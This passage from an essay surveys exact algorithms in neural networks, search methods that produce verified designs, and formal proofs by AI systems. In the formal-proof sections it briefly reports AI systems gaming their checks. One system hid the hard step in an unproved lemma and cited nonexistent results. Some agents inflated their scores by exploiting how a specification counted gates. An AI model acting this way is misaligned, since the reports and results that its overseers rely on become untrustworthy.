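In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of a small transformer trained on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The network had learned a proper algorithm, though not one a person would use.

It treats each number as an angle on a dial and combines the angles of a and b with trigonometric identities. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

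cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k sets how fast the dial turns. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other one. With k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998, so a small numerical error could change the result. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from about five dials with different values of k. A wrong answer that is close on one dial is far away on others.

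This task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can check every one. Language models face a much larger range of problems, and their methods seem less orderly. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied in 2024 how Llama models do short sums in a single pass. According to Bie and colleagues' summary, several independent, flawed mechanisms each help to promote the right answer. For 36 + 59, for example, one rule might favour answers in the nineties and another might favour answers ending in 5, which together pick out 95. Such rules can be very accurate in combination on common problems, but nothing guarantees that the right answer will always get the most support.

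Even a network trained only to add may not learn one rule that works for every column. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* found that a one-layer transformer computes each digit of the answer separately and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. The method taught in school applies the same rule to every column, so a person who has learned it can add numbers of any length. A network with separate machinery for each position has to learn each part separately, and it has no machinery for positions that weren't in its training data.

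### Setting the weights by hand

Exact computation is hard to obtain by training or evolution even though neural networks can represent exact algorithms. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs for tasks such as sorting and counting into transformer weights. The resulting network carries out the program without any training.

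AdderBoard, a 2026 challenge run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers, allows a comparison of hand-set and trained weights on the same task. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs right, and the test program also tries ten edge cases, including the longest carries. The transformer has to use attention and write the answer one digit at a time. The surrounding code must be generic, so it can't line up the digits or keep track of the carry. Shared weights count once toward a transformer's size, and fixed codes that mark each digit's position don't count.

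The smallest hand-set entry on the leaderboard has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained entry has 62. Both scored 100%. Zarechnev (2026) trained a smaller one in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*. Two coding agents produced the first trained entries, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Papailiopoulos explains that hand-set entries can be smaller because their weights don't need to be discoverable by training.

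The designers of the hand-set networks relied on their understanding of addition. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes how one designer guessed that 100 parameters or fewer would be enough, then thought about how attention could do the accumulating. A 36-parameter entry weights the digits by powers of ten, as in ordinary place value. With weights like these, a network can find the carry by testing whether a weighted sum reaches 1. This requires distinguishing 0.999999999 from 1, which is probably why this entry uses 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones.

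Engineers also put a lot of knowledge into the best trained networks. The 62-parameter entry places the ten digits along a circular arc described by only three parameters. Zarechnev trained with many extra long-carry problems at first, then phased them out, which raised the share of runs that learned to add from about 10% to 100%. The rules would also allow evolutionary search, but no listed entry mentions using it.

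The 99% threshold is well short of exactness, since a network that could pass a carry through only two columns would still get about 99.7% of random pairs right. Most of the leading entries scored 100%, but there are 10^20 possible pairs, and 10,000 correct answers on random pairs only put the failure rate below about 0.03%. Hand-set weights, like Flint's hand-written sorting algorithm, can also come with an argument that they are correct.

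### The case for exact learning

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that statistical learning doesn't deliver exactness because correctness on every input isn't its objective. They want researchers to make that the explicit goal, at least for reasoning and algorithmic tasks.

One example uses two rules for comparing binary numbers. The first outputs 1 if the left number is at least as large as the right one, and the second outputs 1 only if the left number is strictly larger. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for two random 50-bit numbers with probability 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion. Until the training data includes a tie, both rules fit it perfectly, so no learning method can determine from the data which one is right. Whichever rule is learned, its average accuracy on random pairs will be almost perfect.

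The general theorem concerns a set of candidate rules. Let ε be the smallest probability that any two of them disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2ε) random examples, every learning method has at least a 25% chance of failing on at least one of the rules. For 50-bit comparison, this threshold is about 560 trillion examples. High average accuracy takes far fewer examples, because inputs too rare to appear in training hardly affect the average.

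György and colleagues argue that standard training methods have no built-in preference for the rule "at least as large" over "strictly larger". Swapping the two numbers in every example and flipping all the labels turns the first rule into the second. A simple neural network trained by gradient descent treats all input positions and both labels alike, so it can't favour either rule until the training data includes a tie. The lower bound therefore applies to this particular rule, even though a learner that always outputs "at least as large" would need no data. A similar result holds for transformers.

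This argument applies less well in practice because it assumes random examples. If examples can be chosen, one labelled tie is enough to distinguish the two comparison rules. György and colleagues also prove that for one type of linear classifier, at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to learn any linear rule on d bits exactly, or 202 for a pair of 50-bit numbers. However, the right examples depend on both the rule and the learner, and anyone who knows a rule well enough to choose them can often write it as a program.

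Training can also destroy an exact solution that a model already has. György and colleagues cite work by Guy Van den Broeck, who started a transformer with weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly and found that ordinary training could ruin the solution. This can happen because the usual loss can be lower for other weights even when the current ones already get every answer right.

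György and colleagues also consider the objection that larger models and more data may remove errors for all practical purposes. Progress on long sums since 2023 supports this objection. They respond that even unlikely mistakes become a safety problem when AI systems have more power to act. Shah's answer to a similar argument from Flint applies here too. A system that needs perfect arithmetic can call a calculator, but the calculator helps only after something has translated the problem into symbols correctly. György and colleagues cite a system that translates mathematics into a formal language. It was right 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on unfamiliar ones.

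The theorems show that random examples and a good average score can't guarantee exactness, but they don't rule out training achieving it, and the 321-weight multiplier may be an example.

### A million steps without an error

Another reply is that a process made of unreliable steps can be reliable if people divide the task finely enough and repeat each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this with their MAKER system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

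MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

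1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of making every move correctly is practically zero with k = 1, about 35% with k = 2, and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and the system made every move correctly.

The voting has to happen at each step. If each call produced a long sequence of moves, two answers would seldom match, and the expected computation would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the vote lead an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

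The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times, but the full run had some unusually hard steps, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or too long, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting makes things worse if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer only 23% of the time. Voting also helps less when voters make the same errors, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. *DIANOIA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. The Neural GPUs would have this problem with long carries, because they all fail on the same sums. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites MAKER as an example of how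 checking small steps can stop errors from building up, but notes that its voting is random repetition, not a deterministic check.

MAKER also got its strategy from people, who wrote an exact method for solving the Towers of Hanoi into every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether language models can carry out a known plan. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had agents divide up the task themselves and called the results promising.

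### Checking every case of one step

Dividing a task into steps can make it easier to test, as well as making voting possible. When two numbers are added, each column involves two digits and possibly a carry. That makes only 200 combinations, which can all be tested in moments. A carry that crosses 19 columns becomes 19 ordinary steps. A long carry depends on columns where the digits add up to 9 and a carry comes in. About one column in 20 is like this, so random tests that missed the long carry will often include the step it depends on.

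Mohsenvand made a trained network provably exact by restricting it to a finite set of inputs. In Sketchpad, an ordinary program lays out a problem as a person would on paper and shows three cells at a time to a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights. For addition, the cells hold two digits and a carry. The network outputs the result for that column, and the program writes it down and moves to the next. Counting blank cells, there are 242 possible inputs for addition and 2,446 for all the operations together, including multiplication, division and square roots.

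Mohsenvand gave a computer-checked proof that if the network is right on every view, it is right on inputs of any length, provided the surrounding program carries out the procedures correctly. The original Qwen model passed 12 of the 2,446 views. After training on the views, it passed all of them. The check took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

The guarantee requires each step to read only its three cells. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests is enough if a step can also read the earlier steps, as it does when a language model reasons in text. For any such set, some network passes every test but makes an error on a longer problem. MAKER's calls don't read the full history either, but each one reads the positions of all 20 disks. The disks have about 3.5 billion legal arrangements, so checking every case would take far more computation.

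The check also has to use the same hardware and number format as the finished system. When Mohsenvand compressed an earlier version to 4-bit numbers, the outputs for some views changed from clearly right to clearly wrong. In the final version, the right output leads by enough on every view that small rounding differences can't change the result.

Sketchpad correctly solved all 220 problems in Mohsenvand's comparison, including the 1,000-digit sums, but the network learned only the individual steps. People supplied the procedures that connect them. For addition, a 242-entry table could replace the network and would be much faster, since each Sketchpad step takes about a tenth of a second.

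## Can search produce exact designs when a proof checks them?

Mohsenvand could show that a trained network was exact because each step had only 2,446 possible inputs. Some evolved designs also need only a finite check, even though they accept unlimited inputs. As with circle packing, the search itself then doesn't need to be reliable.

### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of exchanges, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For three numbers, the exchanges (1,2), (2,3) and (1,2) sort any input. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved networks that sort 16 numbers.

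By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones also sorts every list of 16 numbers. A tester therefore has to check only 65,536 lists, instead of the about 21 trillion ways to order 16 different numbers.

The three-number network shows why. Without its last exchange, it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, which has the 2 ahead of the 1. If we replace every number that is 2 or more with 1, and the rest with 0, the input becomes 1, 1, 0, and the network turns it into 1, 0, 1, which is wrong in the same place. This happens because an exchange depends only on which number is larger, and the replacement never reverses the order of two numbers. Any mistake on ordinary numbers therefore has a matching mistake on zeros and ones, so a network that sorts every input of zeros and ones correctly will sort any numbers correctly.

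Hillis scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, which gave partly working networks some credit. The search first stalled at 65 exchanges, partly because nearly every network soon passed most of the tests. Hillis then evolved the tests as well, calling them "parasites". Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for each list that a neighbouring network failed to sort. This kept the tests difficult, and the best network then used 61 exchanges.

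| 16-input network | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher; Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Evolution with fixed scoring | 65 |
| Evolution with parasites | 61 |

Evolution produced an exact design, but Green's network was still the best known when Hillis wrote. Hillis also started every network with the 32 exchanges that most of the best networks begin with, so evolution had to find only about 29 more. In 1995, however, Hugues Juillé evolved a 13-input network with 45 exchanges, one fewer than the previous best, and evolution.ml's *How Composite Novelty Overcomes Deception and Discovers Minimal Sorting Networks* credits evolution with many of the smallest known networks for more than eight inputs.

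### Matrix multiplication as a list of equations

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are:

- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
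- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅. The bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆.

The top-right entry should be af + bh. Expanding m₃ + m₅ gives af − ah + ah + bh, and the two middle terms cancel. Each of the four letters in the first matrix can pair with each of the four in the second, so this entry gives 16 equations, one for each product's coefficient. The coefficients of af and bh must be 1, and the other 14 must be 0. Strassen's method satisfies all 64 equations for the four entries, so it is correct for every pair of 2×2 matrices.

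The letters can also stand for matrices, because the method never swaps the order of two factors. To multiply 4 × 4 matrices, a program can split each into four 2 × 2 blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and then apply it again to compute each of the seven block products. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

A method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices has to satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Finding such a method is much harder, since one with 48 multiplications has 2,304 coefficients to set.

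| Method for 4 × 4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | Everywhere |
| Strassen, used twice (1969) | 49 | Everywhere |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas and Pernet (2025) | 48 | Everywhere except where 1 + 1 = 0 |

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, used reinforcement learning to search for these methods directly, whereas AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for them. Google DeepMind describes that program as a gradient-based optimiser. It adjusts the coefficients to reduce the errors in the equations, then rounds the coefficients to integers or half-integers so that the equations can be checked exactly. The size of the errors guides the search, but only coefficients that satisfy the equations exactly count as a solution.

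Within weeks, Dumas and Pernet (2025) removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's solution. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, they found a symmetry of the problem that turns the solution into one with only rational coefficients. The search had supplied a correct method, which mathematicians could improve by reasoning even though no person had designed it.

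AlphaEvolve's record applies only to methods that also work on blocks. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that needs 46 multiplications, but it works only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as with ordinary or complex numbers. It therefore can't be applied to blocks, which makes it less useful for large matrices. A method that satisfies the equations exactly can still produce rounding errors when a computer runs it, and some methods magnify these errors more than others. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) addresses this problem for the 48-multiplication method.

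Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a way to search only among correct methods for multiplying matrices. If two products in a method share a factor, their program can change the other factors, and how the results are combined, without changing the final answer. It makes these changes at random until two products merge into one. In 2022 it reduced the number of multiplications needed for 5 × 5 matrices.

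### Circuits and machine code

Exhaustive checks soon become impossible as inputs get larger. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and adders have no zero-one principle to reduce the number of tests. Trying every pair at a billion tests per second would take around 10^22 years.

Engineers can instead use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. To compare a new circuit with an old one, they connect both to the same inputs and add a final gate that outputs 1 if any of the new circuit's outputs differ from the old one's. The solver looks for an input that makes this gate output 1. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the circuits agree on all 2^128 inputs.

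The solver saves time by ruling out many inputs together. Suppose it finds that the final gate can't output 1 when bits 3 and 7 are both 1, regardless of the other 126 bits. That eliminates a quarter of all inputs. If the two adders have a similar structure, the solver can also show that their carries agree in one column and use this result for the next. But these methods don't always help. In the worst case the time grows exponentially, and multipliers are notoriously difficult.

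In 2011, Zdenek Vasicek and Lukas Sekanina used a SAT solver within an evolutionary search to shrink circuits that standard design tools had already optimised. Each candidate was a slightly altered copy of a working circuit, and the search kept it only if the solver proved the two equivalent and the copy had no more gates. Since only a few gates differed, the equivalence check could focus on the part of the circuit they affected. On a set of benchmarks, the evolved circuits had 20% to 40% fewer gates than the tools' versions, though the search took longer to run.

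This approach doesn't need partial credit because the search starts with a correct design and only has to shrink it. However, it can't reach a better circuit if every path there goes through an incorrect one.

STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken introduced in 2013, does allow incorrect candidates. It rewrites short pieces of machine code without loops, scoring each candidate by its number of wrong output bits on test inputs and its estimated running time. It sometimes accepts a worse program, using the same probability rule as the scheme Whitelam and colleagues analysed. Once a program passes the tests, a solver tries to prove that it matches the original, and any counterexample becomes a new test. For one multiplication routine used in cryptography, STOKE produced code that was 1.6 times as fast as a standard compiler's output and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten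 version.

CryptOpt, by Joel Kuepper and colleagues (2023), starts with cryptographic code that already has a correctness proof. It makes random changes that should preserve the code's meaning, such as reordering independent instructions, and times each version on a real processor. A separate program, which has its own machine-checked proof, then checks that the fastest version still does the same calculation. CryptOpt produced the fastest known arithmetic for Curve25519, which protects many web connections, on two recent generations of Intel chips. A modern chip's timing is hard to predict, so measurement is a good way to choose between versions, but correctness depends on the proof.

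Google has used evolved circuits in its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that run its AI models. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication to remove unnecessary bits. Google DeepMind said the change had to pass "robust verification methods", but didn't name them. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that TPU designers validated that the change was correct. Chip designers routinely use a solver to compare old and new circuits, but Google hasn't said whether its engineers did that here.

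AlphaEvolve's white paper adds that tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have had it anyway. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for TPU design, and that engineers built one of its more counterintuitive circuits into the next generation of chips. It gives no measurements for that circuit.

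### Searching for a proof

A solver can't find every proof, but a person or a language model can write one for a proof assistant to check. Lean is a programming language for such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs, because an invented step does no harm if the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

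Evolution has difficulty here because an incomplete proof scores the same as nonsense, as in the Needle problem. To address this, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had a cheaper language model rank unfinished proofs for clarity, plausibility and novelty. They converted the rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, which the evolutionary search used to pick which proofs to develop. The ratings are only the model's judgments, but a mistaken one wastes time and can't make the proof checker accept a false proof.

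The full system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. In failed attempts, it often moved the hard part of the problem into a supporting statement that it left unproved, or relied on supposedly published results that didn't exist. Asking it not to hide the hard part didn't help. Lean treats a proof with any such gap as incomplete, however convincing the rest is.

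Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved problems to a basic agent that only alternated between editing a proof and reading Lean's error messages, and it solved all nine. The full system, which added evolution and a specialised theorem prover, cost between a fifth and half as much on two of the harder problems but roughly twice as much on most of the others. The comparison favours the full system because it used only problems that system had already solved. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve spent 100 generations on a proof of a bound in complex analysis and made only cosmetic edits, although this was a single run without access to tools.

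The same method can search for a design along with its proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues let the agent choose the step sizes of an optimisation algorithm, as well as write the proof, for problems that minimise a value over one variable while maximising it over another. The agent found new step sizes and proved that the algorithm's error falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, improving on the known guarantee.

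### Quantum programs

Proof is especially useful for designs that nobody can run. Ordinary computers can't simulate most programs for hundreds of qubits (quantum bits), and quantum computers large enough to run them don't exist yet. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore used teams of Gemini 4 agents to write quantum programs with Lean proofs of both their correctness and their resource use. The paper measured resource use as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive on error-corrected machines.

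| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating arcsin | over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | over 290 times |
| Energy absorption in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| A light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

Most of the arcsin improvement didn't need proofs. The agents first used a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can simulate, so they could test each program in seconds. This reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10^5, about 1/260 of the earlier figure. They then used formal proofs to check programs with operations that are hard to simulate, which reduced the cost by another 11%.

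The three simulations of physical systems were too large to test. In the fusion program, much of the earlier computation was needed only to allow for arrangements of electrons that physics forbids, those with more than two electrons at the same point on the simulated grid. The agents found a circuit that is correct for permitted arrangements and omits the computation needed only for the others. This reduced the number of simulation steps by a factor of 12.8, but each step requires 1.42 times as much computation.

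The teams shared verified programs on a wiki and discussed unproved ideas in scheduled online conferences. Shirobokov and colleagues attribute an average of 39% of the reduction in required resources in these three simulations to ideas from other teams, though they say credit is often hard to separate. The improved programs still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will have.

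### Proofs for existing software

Proofs about ordinary software used to require years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. People had written the libraries, so Claude was searching for proofs rather than designs.

The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see if any crash it. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a statement about the compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements cover 239 entry points. Each is a claim that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than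 150 million digits. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

The work also uncovered bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory. Random testing is unlikely to try such a case, but a proof can't be completed without covering it. Claude repaired bugs that blocked a proof and then proved the repaired version.

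*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project that took a few weeks. Its total works out at about 750,000 lines per entry point. At that size, proving every candidate in a search would be expensive, but proving only the winner might be practical. The cost also depends on the code. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500, while three specialists had needed five months for a similar task.

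A proof that a program won't crash is also a fairly weak guarantee. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture could have such a proof, just as GenProg's empty list passed a test that only checked whether the output was sorted.

### Trained neural networks

A proof can also check a trained neural network, whose weights no person chose. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling about 3 megabytes, to imitate its original lookup table, which took up about 2 gigabytes. Each network uses measurements such as another aircraft's distance and direction to score five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

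Each network contains 300 units that output max(0, x), which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. With a fixed set of units passing on their inputs and the rest outputting 0, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard solver could check a property of it. But there are 2^300 ways to choose that set, or about 2 × 10^90.

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex in 2017 that avoids most of these cases. For example, suppose a two-unit network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and we must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output is at most 1, but adding these limits shows only that y ≤ 2. If x is positive, however, the second unit outputs 0, so y is at most 1. The same argument works if x is negative, so splitting one unit into two cases is enough. Reluplex splits a unit only when it can't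 settle the question otherwise, and in the ACAS Xu networks it had to split relatively few.

One property Reluplex checked was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved many of the properties, ran out of time on some, and found inputs that violated others. The proofs rule out particular mistakes, but they don't show that a network always agrees with the original table or that the table's advice was good.

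Later verifiers handle much larger networks. Benchmarks in the verification competition VNN-COMP have included an image classifier with 138 million weights. Most of the image properties concern small disturbances, such as whether slightly changing the pixels of one photograph could change its label. Proving such a property doesn't prove that a network recognises stop signs. Large language models also have thousands of times as many weights as the largest of these classifiers.

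### The specification, the model and the checker

Engineers still have to decide what to prove. Metz makes this point in *Cyber Defence* about AI systems that verify software, and adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

Writing down the rule that code should follow can help find bugs even without a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on 21 known bugs that broke such a rule. Claude found 8 of them by trying to write an informal correctness proof when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule.

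A search can exploit a faulty specification just as it can exploit a faulty evaluator. Some of Shirobokov and colleagues' agents improved their programs' official scores by exploiting how the specification counted one type of gate, without improving the circuit. Researchers then had to revise the specification. An independent verifier also confirmed that each submission left the theorem unchanged, since an agent could otherwise prove an easier theorem.

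A sound specification can still limit a search by being too strict. The program for the light-driven reaction had to be correct even for physically impossible states to match the earlier work, so the agents couldn't use the kind of shortcut that made the fusion program more efficient.

Mistakes in the specification also affect mathematics. When Tsoukalas and colleagues' system solved two Erdős problems, experts realised that the word "density" in the original statements was ambiguous. They corrected the wording, and the system solved the new versions too. For the number sequences, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms. This catches some translation errors but not all, because two different sequences can begin with the same terms.

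Careful design can reduce how much people have to read. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared framework that ties each claim about a quantum algorithm's correctness and resource use to the same execution. Once people have audited the framework, they need to review less than 1% of the code each algorithm imports. But June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that leaving the specification to AI could give developers a false sense of security.

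A proof also relies on a model of the world around the design. The library proofs assume one thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a RISC-V processor and Linux system that behave as modelled. Nobody could have proved Thompson's evolved circuit correct from its logic diagram, because it depended on electrical effects that such diagrams leave out. Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed altered images that fooled a neural network, even though a verifier had certified it as robust to such alterations, because the verifier had not accounted properly for these errors.

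The proved design may also differ from the running code. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic and others, produces evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code, and somebody has to compare them by hand. Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis sells software testing, says in Inc. Russia that the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws by testing.

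Proofs still prevent many errors in practice. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah generated random C programs to look for bugs in compilers, and they found some in every compiler they tried. In CompCert, a compiler that is partly proved correct, they found bugs only in the unproved parts after about six years of processor time.

Finally, engineers have to trust the checker. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but its kernel has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to treat such versions as completely independent. Some newer checkers have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),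 the groups that confirmed the 17-million-line proof used several checkers, including two of this kind.

A search can even be used to speed up its own checker, as long as a slower, trusted checker verifies the final result. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes using AlphaEvolve to find combinatorial structures for proofs in theoretical computer science. Checking each structure was slow, so the researchers also had AlphaEvolve evolve checking programs that ran up to 10,000 times as fast. They confirmed the final structure with the original method, so a mistake in the evolved checker could have misdirected the search but not made the result wrong.

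### Requirements that can't be stated or decided

Some requirements are too vague to prove. Nobody has exactly defined a helpful answer, or which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Flint's suggested property for advanced AI, that it always tries to do what people want, has the same problem. Engineers can prove narrower properties, for example that a program never sends data to an unapproved address. They can also define a pedestrian as whatever a particular classifier labels as one, but the proof then depends on that classifier being right.

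Other requirements are exact, but no procedure can always determine whether a design meets them. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no program can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. For any program M, we can write a second program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. M never stops if and only if this second program is equivalent to one that always outputs 0, so a program that could always check equivalence would solve Turing's problem.

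Even very small programs can be hard to analyse. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) reports that a Gemini-based system found rules describing the behaviour of 11 Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, and proved those rules in Lean. Each machine has only six internal states, but even with the rules, nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 ever stops.

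Turing's result doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. Digital circuits without memory and code without loops avoid the problem because a solver could in principle try every input. For other programs, a search can reject any candidate that comes without a proof. If the checker is sound, the search will never accept a program that violates the specification, though it will sometimes reject a correct one.

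## Does better performance cost interpretability?

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally needs complex methods. His main example was the random forest, which grows many decision trees on random variations of the data and combines their predictions by vote. A person can follow a single decision tree, which is a flowchart of simple questions, but can't follow the combined vote of hundreds. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

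Forests had lower error rates than single trees on all ten datasets in his comparison, but the gap varied widely. When recognising letters from measurements of their images, a forest got 3.4% wrong and a single tree 12.4%. On a diabetes dataset, the figures were 24.2% and 25.3%.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected the trade-off between performance and interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argued that simple models usually perform almost as well as complex ones on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure.

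One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts whose workings are secret. Both are right only about two-thirds of the time. When an outcome depends mostly on unrecorded factors, a complex model can't predict it much better than a simple one.

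Rudin also objected to keeping a black box and explaining it with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model always gave the same answers, people could use it instead. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about the black box in the other 10% of cases.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin's case relies on an idea Breiman introduced in the same 2001 paper, that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a prediction formula, and many of those formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest.

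The Rashomon set contains every model in some class F whose loss L is within a tolerance ε of the best model f*:

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

If the Rashomon set is large, it may well include a readable model. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr proved a version of this claim. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it, and the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ. The simple model within δ of the ball's centre is then also in the set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model. Measuring the set directly is usually impractical, but Semenova and colleagues suggest treating similar accuracy across several quite different learning methods as a sign that it is large.

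In a 2015 paper, Rich Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor.

| Model | Readable? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Sum of one curve per variable | Yes | 0.854 |
| The same, plus selected pairs of variables | Yes | 0.858 |
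| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
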